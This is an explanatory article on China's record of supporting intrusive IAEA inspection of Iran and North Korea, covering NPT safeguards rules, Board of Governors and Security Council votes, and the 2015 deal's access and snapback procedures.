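# China's support for intrusive inspection of Iran and North Korea

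## What is intrusive inspection, and who can be made to accept it?

China is one of five states whose nuclear arsenals the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises, and no international inspector has a right to enter its weapons plants. It has also voted for, negotiated and at times drafted rules that send inspectors into Iran and North Korea, some of them much stricter than any it accepts at home. The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspection becomes intrusive when inspectors may go beyond what a state has declared, by visiting places it never listed, taking samples, interviewing staff or watching a plant around the clock. Whether China's two positions contradict each other depends a good deal on which inspections treaty law obliges each state to accept.

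### The two classes of NPT member

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China first tested in October 1964 and so qualifies, along with France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any other state that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

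Article III places the duty to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, on the non-nuclear-weapon states alone. Each must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states took on other duties, chiefly not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty provides no inspectors to check either. The five do have voluntary-offer agreements, under which a state lists civilian sites and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), these offers were made partly because other countries worried that inspection would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

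Iran belongs to the larger class. Its comprehensive agreement has been in force since 15 May 1974 (IAEA, 2026), and no Iranian government has left the treaty. When China votes for inspection of Iran's declared plants, it is asking Iran to do what it has already promised.

North Korea's position is harder to state. It joined the NPT in December 1985 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. On 12 March 1993 it announced that it would withdraw, which the treaty permits on three months' notice, but on 11 June it suspended the announcement, about a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the 1993 notice in a declaration reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, claiming "automatic and immediate" effect and complete freedom from the safeguards agreement. Days earlier, on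 6 January, the IAEA's governing board had passed a resolution (IAEA (2003)) describing North Korea as a party to the treaty and the agreement as still binding.

It is unsettled whether North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was valid. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation), neither the treaty's members nor the UN Security Council ever issued an agreed statement on the withdrawal, and the IAEA, which is not a party to the treaty, considers that it has no standing to decide. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as NPT membership, so if the withdrawal was valid, it also ended North Korea's duty to admit inspectors across the whole country. The remaining basis for inspection would then be the Security Council's demand in October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test, that North Korea return to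 the treaty and accept IAEA safeguards. North Korea has done neither, and in September 2026 Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* reported that it still rejects the agency's authority.

### A ladder of intrusiveness

The IAEA has no general power to inspect wherever it likes. Its Statute provides for access "at all times to all places and data", but only for projects the agency assists or arrangements it has been asked to police. In other cases, access depends on the relevant agreement. John Carlson, writing about North Korea for the website 38 North, says the mandate can be as wide or as narrow as the parties make it. Most moves to more intrusive inspection therefore need new consent from the state concerned.

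**Declared sites.** A state with a comprehensive agreement starts by reporting all its nuclear material, and inspectors compare that report with the plant's records and the material itself. On routine visits they may go only to agreed "strategic points". They normally give 24 hours' notice where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, although some visits can be unannounced. The rules also cap routine inspections of a reactor at 50 inspector-days a year. Even this limited access can reveal discrepancies. North Korea filed its initial report on 4 May 1992, according to a 1993 IAEA document, and inspections began that month. Inspectors soon found that the plutonium it had declared did not match the nuclear waste, which suggested that there was undeclared plutonium.

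**Early design information.** Under the original rule, a state had to send the IAEA preliminary designs for a new plant 180 days before nuclear material went in, so a government could secretly build an entire enrichment hall without breaking the rules. In 1992 the IAEA's board approved a revised clause, modified Code 3.1, which requires the design as soon as the government decides to build. Inspectors can then check the building during construction. Each state accepts the clause through an exchange of letters.

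In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a bench or a duct with ultraclean cotton, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The particles' isotopes can reveal what people handled in the room, including in the past. Iran's present dispute with the IAEA grew out of such traces. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) describes how the agency spent years investigating uranium particles found at undeclared Iranian sites without getting a satisfactory explanation.

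**The Additional Protocol.** For decades inspectors concentrated on what states declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme with a comprehensive agreement in force, and the IAEA cites that discovery, together with later events in North Korea, as the reason for the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997. A state that accepts this optional agreement must report on its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, equipment manufacture and exports. It must also give inspectors access to places that hold no declared material. Inspectors must give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for places such as an unmarked workshop on a reactor site they are already visiting.

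Inspectors may not use access under the protocol to check declarations mechanically, and the host can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information useful to bomb-makers. Inspectors also use the protocol sparingly. In one reporting period, as pandemic restrictions eased, they carried out 2,262 inspections, 676 checks of plant designs and 140 visits under the protocol, according to figures carried by Hiroshima for Peace. The protocol adds confidence about the whole country. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that with both agreements in force the IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

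A comprehensive safeguards agreement gives the IAEA one tool for undeclared places, the special inspection. The IAEA can request one if it considers a state's information inadequate, and the inspection may cover locations outside the routine list. The state must consult at once, but inspectors still need its agreement to enter, except under a separate clause for urgent cases. Such a request comes close to an accusation. In February 1993, the IAEA's head requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea that seemed to be connected with waste storage, and North Korea refused.

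**Continuous monitoring.** From November 1994 the IAEA kept a permanent presence at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, to verify a freeze that Pyongyang had agreed with Washington. It used cameras and seals to cover the times when inspectors weren't watching. The arrangement lasted until December 2002, when North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. The 2015 Iran deal combined continuous monitoring with its own special access rules.

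**Access ordered by the Security Council.** A binding Council decision applies to a state whether or not it has signed the relevant safeguards agreement, so this is the only form of access that clearly applies to North Korea today. The October 2006 demand is the obvious example. However, not every paragraph of such a resolution is binding. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the Iran deal, "requests" reports from the IAEA's Director General in one paragraph and "decides", under Article 41 of the UN Charter, in another (reprinted in the NPT handbook of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Article 41 covers sanctions and other measures short of force, and a decision under it binds every UN member, while a request does not.

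The Security Council can also add rules to ordinary safeguards. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) covers both Iran's safeguards agreement and the Council's resolutions. But such rules don't get inspectors into a site when a state refuses, and inspectors have not been inside North Korea's Yongbyon complex since April 2009.

### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

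Article XII.C of the Statute sets out what should happen when a state breaks its agreement. Inspectors report the non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, the IAEA's 35-state governing body. The Board calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The article *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* treats the Board's formal finding as a separate step and says the last steps can happen together or one after another.

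On paper, reporting non-compliance to the Security Council is automatic, since the Statute uses "shall" at every stage. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* contrasts that theory with the politics of doing it, and the time between finding and referral has varied widely. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna think tank on disarmament, counted only six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to that year. The Board found North Korea in breach and referred it on the same day, 1 April 1993. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not refer it until February 2006, as diplomats quoted by MyJoyOnline recalled in June 2025. The Board found Iran in non-compliance again that month, and voted to report it to the Council almost fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026.

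The June 2025 resolution had already described Iran's conduct as raising questions "within the competence" of the Security Council, according to the Saudi Gazette. The phrase comes from another part of the Statute, Article III.B.4, which requires the IAEA to notify the Council of such questions. The Board had used the same wording in 2005, according to the Arms Control Association. The Board can therefore declare that a case falls within the Council's competence without yet sending it there, and diplomats have used the delay to bargain.

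China can veto a resolution in the Security Council in New York but not on the Board in Vienna. Each of the Board's 35 members has one vote and none has a veto. A simple majority of those voting decides everything except the budget and a few reserved questions. The September 2026 resolution passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, although China, Russia and Niger voted against it. In the Security Council, a substantive resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members, of which China is one. Murphy judged concrete Council action against Iran unlikely for this reason.

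China's votes reveal more in the Council, where it has a veto, than on the Board, where it does not. A Chinese "no" on the Board registers displeasure but may not block anything. In the Council, China can abstain to let a resolution pass without endorsing it, but it cannot claim it was outvoted. Every inspection demand the Council has adopted since the People's Republic took China's seat in 1971 passed because Beijing voted for it or chose not to block it.

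### Rule, finding and penalty

A government can support inspections in at least three different ways. It can back a rule that a state must admit inspectors, as the UN Security Council did over North Korea in 2006. It can back a finding that the state broke the rule, as a majority of the IAEA Board did over Iran in June 2025. It can also back a penalty for the breach.

The Council has the power to impose most of the serious penalties, but the Board can impose some small ones. The Board can cut off the IAEA's technical help, as it did to North Korea in June 1994 (except for medical projects), and it can ask for supplied equipment back. Suspending a member's privileges takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all IAEA members.

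A government can hold any of these positions without the others. It might accept that Iran owes inspectors access and still vote against a finding because it thinks the evidence is weak or the timing is bad. It might also accept the finding but prefer talks to sanctions. In September 2026 China voted against reporting Iran to the Council, but that vote alone does not establish that Beijing thinks Iran may keep inspectors out.

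That defence becomes less convincing with repetition, though. A government that endorses the rule but opposes every finding and penalty gives the inspected state very little reason to comply, whatever that government believes about the rule. This matters in practice now because Iran has not let inspectors back into the enrichment plants that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025, and the IAEA cannot account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium.

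## What inspections did China help to impose on Iran up to 2015?

In September 2005, China abstained when the IAEA's Board of Governors voted on whether Iran's years of undeclared nuclear work amounted to non-compliance. In 2012 it sponsored a Board resolution that criticised Iran for keeping inspectors out of a military base, and in 2015 it agreed to inspection terms stricter than those in the IAEA's standard agreements. Throughout this period, China bargained hard over the penalties Iran should face for refusing inspections.

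### Five votes in Vienna

The resolution of 24 September 2005 passed by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions, according to Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005). Venezuela cast the only vote against, and China abstained alongside Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and seven others. DW reported that Russia had first tried to remove an automatic referral to the Security Council from the draft, but that the European Union rejected its amendments.

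That day, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), the Board urged Iran to go beyond both its safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol by giving inspectors access to individuals, procurement papers, dual-use equipment and "certain military owned workshops". It also urged Iran to ratify the protocol, which Iran had signed in December 2003. The Board put off deciding when to report Iran to the Council.

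The IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, and this time China voted in favour. The vote was 27 to three, with five abstentions, according to Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006). China's vote resulted from a bargain. According to Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, China and Russia agreed at a meeting on 30 January to back the report if the Council took no action until after the Board's March session. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Panel Puts Iran on Notice* describes the delay as a Russian demand that China supported. China had accepted both the finding and the referral, but had also secured Iran about a month to avoid action by the Council.

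Iran had warned that it would end its voluntary cooperation, and the day after the vote, Kerr reports, it stopped acting as though the Additional Protocol were in force. By 12 February the IAEA had, at Iran's request, removed the seals and cameras that the basic safeguards agreement did not require. Iran thus allowed less inspection after a resolution that had called for more, which gave Beijing some grounds for its later caution about pressure.

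The Board did not pass another resolution on Iran for almost four years. In September 2009, the existence of a secret enrichment plant near Qom became public. On 27 November the Board called on Iran to stop building it and to confirm that it had no other undeclared plants. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* gives the vote as 25 to three, with China in favour, six abstentions and one member absent. WikiLeaks' *Cable 09UNVIEVIENNA544* (2009), an American diplomatic telegram, reports that China's delegation had no instructions to co-sponsor the text, but that the final version included Chinese wording on a diplomatic solution. It also reports that the United States and Russia spoke in support at the Board, while China did not speak.

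On 18 November 2011 the Board took up Iran again, after an IAEA report on suspected weapons research, and passed a resolution by 32 votes to two, with one abstention. The US State Department's *Iran IAEA Resolution Passes (SBU)* (2011) lists China among the 32 in favour. Stabroek News' *UN nuclear watchdog board rebukes defiant Iran* (2011) describes the resolution as a compromise that included no concrete punitive steps because Russia and China opposed cornering Iran.

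China went furthest on 13 September 2012, when it was one of six sponsors of an IAEA Board resolution on Iran, according to the Arms Control Association. The six negotiated the wording for days, according to Rappler, and the agreed text singled out Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the Parchin military base. The Board adopted it by 31 votes to one, with three abstentions. By contrast, in June 2024 China and Russia cast the only two votes against a resolution on Iran, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024).

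### What the Security Council made compulsory

The UN Security Council could require Iran to give inspectors access, whereas the IAEA Board could only urge it to. Between July 2006 and June 2010, the Council passed five resolutions that put new demands or penalties on Iran, and China voted for all of them.

**Resolution 1696** passed on 31 July 2006 by 14 votes to one, with Qatar against. According to the UN (2006) account of the meeting, the Council demanded that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment and reprocessing (the separation of plutonium from used fuel), with the IAEA verifying the suspension. The Council used softer language about wider inspection, and only "called upon" Iran to act in line with the Additional Protocol and accept any transparency measures the IAEA requested. The resolution imposed no sanctions but warned of them if Iran had not complied by 31 August. In *Remarks by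 Ambassador Liu Zhemin of China Following a Vote*, Liu (2006) said that China wanted to strengthen the IAEA's authority and help it resolve the open questions about Iran.

The most important resolution was 1737, which the Security Council adopted unanimously on 23 December 2006. In paragraph 8, the Council decided that Iran "shall provide such access and cooperation as the IAEA requests" to verify the suspension and resolve all outstanding issues (UN, 2006). The paragraph has no list of sites, no notice period and no exception for military bases. The IAEA's own reports defined the outstanding issues, so Iran's duty could grow as the investigation did. Ten months after Iran had withdrawn its voluntary cooperation, China helped to replace it with a legal obligation, leaving only ratification of the Additional Protocol as a request.

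The same resolution imposed the first sanctions, which restricted nuclear and missile supplies and froze the assets of named people and firms. France, Germany and Britain sponsored it, and Russia's ambassador called the consultations long and difficult. In *Statement by China's Permanent Representative to the U.N., Ambassador Wang Guangya*, Wang (2006) stressed that the sanctions were limited and reversible, and that the Council would suspend them if Iran suspended enrichment. He also insisted that the IAEA remained the main mechanism for dealing with Iran and that the Council could not handle the matter alone.

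The Council adopted **Resolution 1747** on 24 March 2007, again unanimously. *Iran UNSC Voting Record* (2016), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also gives the vote as 15–0, but it misdates the resolution to 2006 and lists that year's Council members. The resolution banned Iranian arms exports and froze the assets of more individuals, including Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a defence ministry scientist. According to his entry in the UN (2007) text, Iran had refused an IAEA request to interview him. The limits on lending were weaker, as the Council only called on states not to make new loans to the Iranian government, with exceptions for humanitarian and development purposes. China's representative said that the sanctions should not affect normal trade and finance with Iran.

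Iran had disputed the IAEA's right to check design information under modified Code 3.1, the early-design rule. In the preamble to Resolution 1803 of 3 March 2008, the Security Council sided with the IAEA, stating that a state cannot suspend the code unilaterally and that inspectors may verify a facility's design at any stage of construction, whether or not it holds nuclear material (UN 2008). By voting for the resolution, China endorsed the view that a government cannot unilaterally withdraw its consent to an inspection rule it has accepted. The resolution passed by 14 votes to none. Indonesia abstained, arguing that Iran was cooperating and that more sanctions would not help.

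Resolution 1929 passed on 9 June 2010 with 12 votes in favour. Brazil and Turkey voted against, and Lebanon abstained. The resolution made modified Code 3.1 compulsory for Iran and required it to give the IAEA access without delay to the sites, equipment, people and documents the agency requested. It also widened the arms embargo and the restrictions on banks and shipping. Brazil and Turkey had just negotiated a fuel-swap agreement with Tehran as an alternative to sanctions. According to the UN (2010), China's ambassador, Li Baodong, welcomed that agreement but still voted for sanctions, saying they must be proportionate to Iran's actual nuclear activities and must not affect Iranians' daily lives.

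Bargaining among the major powers shaped much of the final text. Brazil complained that the permanent members and one outside state had negotiated for a month behind closed doors. In IPS's *Brazil, Turkey Defy U.S. on Nuke Vote Against Iran* (2010), the political scientist Stephen Zunes credited the long talks with keeping the sanctions targeted. Across the five resolutions, the concessions that China announced or that reporters attributed to it concerned timing, trade and the reversibility of sanctions, and none narrowed the IAEA's access.

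### The inspection terms of the 2015 deal

China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with Iran on 14 July 2015. Six days later the UN Security Council unanimously endorsed it in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which reprints the whole agreement. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and for ten years it would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges at its Natanz plant. Inspectors had to check that Iran kept to these limits and look for secret nuclear work elsewhere.

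Most of the periods ran from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when the main sanctions fell away.

| What inspectors could check | How | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore concentrate, produced in Iran or bought abroad | Tracking all of it to a conversion plant | 25 years |
| Centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | Counting and numbering each item, with continuous monitoring of the machines that make them | 20 years |
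| Enrichment buildings at Natanz | Regular access, daily if the IAEA asks | 15 years |
| The Fordow plant near Qom | Regular access, daily if the IAEA asks, to confirm that it holds no nuclear material | 15 years |
| Centrifuges in storage | Continuous monitoring | 15 years |
| Enrichment levels | Online measuring devices and electronic seals | 15 years or longer |
| Undeclared sites | A procedure with fixed deadlines | 15 years |
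| Designs of new plants | Modified Code 3.1 | As long as Iran's safeguards agreement lasts |
| The programme as a whole | The Additional Protocol, applied provisionally | No end date; Iran to seek ratification after eight years at most |

The longest inspection periods cover uranium ore concentrate and centrifuge rotor tubes, because a secret enrichment plant would need both uranium and centrifuges. If inspectors tracked every drum of concentrate from the mill and every rotor tube from the machine that formed it, Iran would have to build a second, hidden supply chain before it could run a hidden plant. Inspectors could therefore make cheating harder even without knowing where a hidden plant might be.

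Provisional application meant that Iran would follow the Additional Protocol at once, while its parliament put off the vote on ratification. This was a weak point, because Iran had already abandoned voluntary application once. For that reason, Hibbs (2015) recalls in *The Aim of IAEA Verification in Iran*, the six powers had expected in 2013 that Iran would commit to ratifying within a year. The final terms let Iran withhold ratification as leverage over American lawmakers who might resist lifting sanctions. In his account, the powers were betting that sanctions relief and the threat of losing it would keep Iran compliant.

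Iran agreed to raise the number of inspectors it would accept to between 130 and 150 within nine months, and to give them long-term visas and offices at its nuclear sites. *Vigorous Verification in Iran* (Hibbs, 2016) estimates that inspecting Iran cost about $10.4 million a year, more than any other country except Japan. The IAEA was setting up a task force of 70 professionals, 45 of them inspectors, who were spending an average of 110 days a year in the field instead of the usual 80. Hibbs also found that the deal assigned nobody to verify Iran's promise not to work on the design of a nuclear explosive, and that the IAEA's public reports became less detailed because Iran had insisted on confidentiality.

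When China voted for these inspections of Iran, it also agreed to limit their reach. In paragraph 27, the Council decided that the deal's provisions applied only between Iran and the other participants and should not be treated as precedents for any other state or for international law.

### A refused site, day by day

If the IAEA suspects that Iran is assembling centrifuges in an undeclared warehouse, it first tells Iran why and asks for an explanation. The deal sets no deadline for this exchange. Alterman, a critic of the procedure writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, points out that the well-known 24-day period begins only when the IAEA then requests access.

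- **Day 0.** Iran's explanation has not satisfied the IAEA, which requests access in writing and gives its reasons.
- **Days 0 to 14.** Iran refuses, or offers some other way to settle the question, and the two sides try to agree.
- **Days 14 to 21.** If they cannot, the dispute goes to the Joint Commission, the body of all the deal's participants, which has seven days to advise on what Iran must do.
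- **Days 21 to 24.** Iran has three days to carry it out.

China accepted in advance that others on the Joint Commission might send inspectors into Iran over its objection. The commission had eight members with one vote each: Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. It normally decided by consensus, so any member could block a decision. But *Annex IV*, the commission's rules as published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), required only five votes in access disputes and set no quorum. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, noted that the United States and the Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China five to three. With no quorum, the three could not have prevented a decision by staying away.

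The majority had no votes to spare, though. If Germany, say, had abstained because it thought the evidence was weak, the other four would have needed China's or Russia's vote. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had only four votes between them, so no access order could pass without support from China, Russia or Iran.

Critics also worried about what Iran could do with 24 days. Uranium is hard to clean away completely, and inspectors later found particles of it at undeclared Iranian sites. But a room where engineers had only assembled parts or tested explosives might hold much less evidence. Alterman goes further and says the process shut inspectors out of any site Iran called military, but the deal's wording doesn't support that. Under paragraph 74 of its first annex, requests must not be "aimed at interfering with" Iranian military activities,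 which restricts the purpose of a visit but not its location. Iran would no doubt have argued for Alterman's broader reading.

If Iran still kept the warehouse locked on day 24, a participant could begin the deal's general dispute procedure. That allowed 15 days in the Joint Commission, 15 more for foreign ministers or an advisory panel, and then five back in the commission. The complaint could then go to the Security Council for 30 days. Without extensions, Iran would face the return of UN sanctions 89 days after the IAEA first asked to enter.

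### How snapback set aside China's veto

Ordinarily China can block new UN sanctions with its veto. The deal's negotiators got round this by changing the question that the Council votes on. The UN Security Council wrote the procedure, known as snapback, into resolution 2231:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it considers "significant non-performance" by another participant. It should first have exhausted the dispute procedure.
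2. Any Council member may then table a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody has done so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on that draft within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the draft fails, the Council's six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

A veto in step 3 therefore brings the sanctions back, and the complaining state can cast that veto if it is a permanent member. The sanctions would then return even if China and the other 13 members voted to protect Iran. The resolution allows the Council to "decide otherwise", but that would take another resolution, which the same state could veto.

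Accepting snapback was a real but limited concession by China. Snapback could restore only six named resolutions, all of which China had voted for. China gave up control over when they might return but kept its veto over anything new. If nobody had used the procedure, it would have expired in October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. The terms also protected foreign companies, which suited China and other countries trading with Iran. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed, provided the work was consistent with the deal and the resolutions.

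Snapback would revive paragraph 8 of resolution 1737, which requires Iran to give the IAEA whatever access it requests. But Iran had stated on the record that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal. Inspectors would then lose the daily visits, the rotor counts and the deadlines, and regain a sweeping legal right that Iran had resisted since 2006. Britain, France and Germany used snapback in 2025, despite China's objections.

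### China in the talks and at Arak

China's role in the negotiations is harder to trace than its votes. The deal attributes its terms to the six powers collectively, so the text does not show whether China proposed, merely accepted or tried to soften any particular inspection clause.

In June 2006 China and the five other powers jointly offered Iran a long-term settlement, which the Security Council endorsed in resolution 1696 and attached in full to resolution 1747. The six would reaffirm Iran's right to nuclear energy, support the building of new light-water reactors and suspend discussion of Iran in the Council once talks resumed. Iran would have to address the IAEA's outstanding concerns. By 2012 the six were describing their approach as one of "reciprocity" and step-by-step progress, and the IAEA's Board recalled this wording in its September resolution, IAEA (2012). The 2015 deal took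 the same form. At the Lausanne talks in March 2015, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, put forward four points of his own. These also concerned how the parties should bargain, including by reciprocal steps, and did not address the details of inspection.

China's most concrete job was at Arak, where Iran was building a 40-megawatt reactor cooled by heavy water and fuelled with natural uranium. Reactors of this kind are well suited to producing plutonium for weapons. Iran said the reactor was for peaceful purposes, but by September 2005 the IAEA's Board had repeatedly called on Iran to reconsider the project.

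Under the deal, Iran would remove the calandria, the vessel at the reactor's core, and fill its openings with concrete so that inspectors could confirm it was unusable. Iran would rebuild the reactor to a new design with a maximum power of 20 megawatts and a core of about 350 kilograms of uranium oxide enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. The new reactor would produce less plutonium, and none of weapon grade in normal operation. Iran would also send the reactor's spent fuel abroad throughout the reactor's lifetime, so that no stock of plutonium could build up.

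Iran remained the owner and project manager. A working group of the other participants, co-chaired by China and the United States, would help it with the design, equipment and possible funding. Chinese and Iranian companies signed the first commercial contract for the redesign in April 2017. After the United States left the deal, Britain replaced it as co-chair.

The IAEA would monitor construction and report to the working group, which had to confirm that Iran was building what the Joint Commission had approved. China was thus helping to build the reactor and also certifying that Iran kept to the agreed design. The Council exempted the Arak work from sanctions and provided that the exemption would survive snapback, so China could expect to continue the project even if the rest of the deal collapsed.

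### Why China went along, and how much it diluted

Observers usually offer four motives for China's conduct, and the votes fit each of them to some degree.

China's most obvious interest in Iran was energy. It bought Iranian oil, as DW noted at the time of the first abstention, and had every reason to keep the supply open. That interest helps explain why China made sure that none of the Council's resolutions banned the purchase of Iranian oil. It explains China's votes less well, because China voted for resolution 1737 when a government that cared only about its supplier could have vetoed it or at least abstained.

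China also wanted to avoid a war. Wang told the Council in 2006 that his country did not wish to see "new turbulences in the Middle East". Inspection offered an alternative to bombing, and sanctions short of force kept the matter in the Council, where China had a say. This would explain why China supported the IAEA and disliked cornering Iran.

The evidence on relations with Washington is more indirect. China voted in favour after the major powers had agreed a common text, and in 2009 its delegation was willing to vote with the Americans but not to speak in favour of the resolution. China may have been accommodating Washington, or it may have agreed with the substance and not wanted to annoy Tehran; the telegram does not show which.

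Chinese diplomats spoke mainly of non-proliferation and the authority of the IAEA. Such statements were easy to make, but China also took two harder steps. It sponsored the 2012 resolution on Parchin and agreed that others could outvote it on access. These steps are the best reasons to think that Beijing meant at least part of what it said.

China and Russia voted the same way in all ten of these votes, five in Vienna and five in New York. Both abstained in 2005 and switched to support four months later. China may have had firm views of its own about Iran, but it never had to defend them in these votes without Russia's support.

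Critics say China weakened the pressure on Iran while continuing to profit from trade, and there is plenty of evidence to support them. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions 15 months after the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance, partly because China and Russia had negotiated a delay. The 2011 resolution contained no penalties. Meanwhile, Iran went from testing a cascade of ten centrifuges in February 2006 to enriching uranium to 20 per cent by 2010.

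Beijing replied that sanctions were a means of getting Iran back to the table, and that harsh ones would drive it away. Events in February 2006 lend this some support, since the IAEA lost its cameras in Iran after a fairly mild resolution. China's position also has a more practical defence. If China had vetoed a tougher draft, that draft would have placed no obligation on Iran, whereas the milder resolution 1737 required Iran to admit inspectors and every other state to enforce the sanctions.

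That defence is convincing on the legal duty to admit inspectors but much less so on getting Iran to comply. Iran resisted the access demands of 2006 to 2010 and accepted stricter ones in 2015. In between, the United States and the European Union imposed their own sanctions on Iran's oil sales and banks. Those sanctions make up most of the deal's long list of sanctions to be lifted, which suggests they were the ones Iran most wanted removed. China had kept comparable sanctions out of the Council's resolutions. It then helped to write the inspection terms, which Iran accepted under pressure that came largely from others.

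## Does China still support inspections in Iran?

Chinese diplomats still tell the IAEA's Board of Governors that Iran's nuclear programme needs strict verification. But since June 2020, China has voted against every Board resolution pressing Iran to cooperate with inspectors. In November 2026, it joined Russia and Iran in setting conditions for the inspectors' return.

### From the American withdrawal to the cut of February 2021

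President Donald Trump took the United States out of the 2015 deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. At first Iran kept to the deal's limits and continued to admit inspectors under its terms. On 6 July 2018 China joined Iran, Russia and the Europeans in a ministerial statement recalling that the IAEA had just confirmed Iran's compliance for the eleventh time. Strict inspection helped Beijing argue that Washington, not Tehran, had broken the deal, because the inspectors' reports showed that Iran was complying. In 2019 Iran began to exceed the enrichment limits, but it still applied the Additional Protocol, so inspectors could measure each breach.

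In early 2020, Iran refused to let inspectors into two undeclared sites. On 19 June, the IAEA's Board of Governors called on Iran to admit them. China voted against the resolution, the first time it had opposed a Board resolution on Iran. The IAEA had requested access under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then applying as part of a deal that China had helped to negotiate. About two months after the vote, following talks with the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, Iran agreed to open both sites.

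Iran cut inspections much further the following winter. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the defence ministry scientist whom the Security Council had sanctioned in 2007. Iran's parliament responded with a law ordering the government to end the extra inspections unless sanctions relief came quickly. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, modified Code 3.1 (the early-design rule) and the deal's own monitoring measures. Inspectors could still visit declared plants under the basic safeguards agreement. Iran agreed with Grossi to leave some cameras running temporarily, but it kept the recordings.

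In June 2023, China blamed Washington for Iran's departures from the deal. In the *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2023), reproduced by Iran Watch, the delegation called the American withdrawal "the fundamental reason of the current predicament" and described Iran's renewed nuclear activities as "countermeasures". It urged support for dialogue between Iran and the IAEA and opposed the "politicization of safeguards issues", but did not ask Iran to restore the access it had withdrawn.

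This argument has some merit for the Additional Protocol. Iran had agreed to apply the protocol in return for sanctions relief, and the relief had largely gone. The argument is much weaker for modified Code 3.1. In 2008 China voted for a Security Council resolution stating that no country may suspend that code unilaterally, which is what Iran did in 2021.

China never had to vote on Iran's cut to inspections. Britain, France and Germany drafted a critical resolution for the Board's March 2021 meeting but withdrew it to leave room for talks.

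### Nine resolutions, nine votes against

The Board passed nine resolutions on Iran between June 2020 and September 2026. The tallies give votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Date | What the Board demanded or decided | Tally | China's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2020 | Access without delay to two undeclared sites | 25–2–7 | Against, with Russia |
| 8 June 2022 | Urgent answers about uranium traces at three undeclared sites | 30–2–3 | Against, with Russia |
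| 17 November 2022 | Explanations, documents, samples and access to settle the same questions | 26–2–5 | Against, with Russia |
| 5 June 2024 | Answers on the two sites still in dispute, and an end to Iran's barring of experienced inspectors | 20–2–12 | Against, with Russia |
| 21 November 2024 | Urgent cooperation, and a comprehensive report by the Director General | 19–3–12 | Against, with Russia and Burkina Faso |
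| 12 June 2025 | A finding that Iran was in non-compliance, and a demand that it put this right | 19–3–11 | Against, with Russia and Burkina Faso |
| 20 November 2025 | Full compliance, and an account of the enriched uranium and the bombed sites | 19–3–12 | Against, with Russia and Niger |
| 10 June 2026 | Complete information on the uranium stock, and access to nuclear sites | 21–3–10 | Against, with Russia and Niger |
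| 9 September 2026 | A report to the Security Council, and a renewed demand that Iran remedy its non-compliance | 23–3–8 | Against, with Russia and Niger |

China could have abstained, as it did in 2005. Brazil, South Africa, India, Egypt and Thailand all abstained in September 2026, according to *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Abstaining let those governments withhold support for the pressure without rejecting the demand. China instead rejected the resolutions, including those that asked for little more than access and answers.

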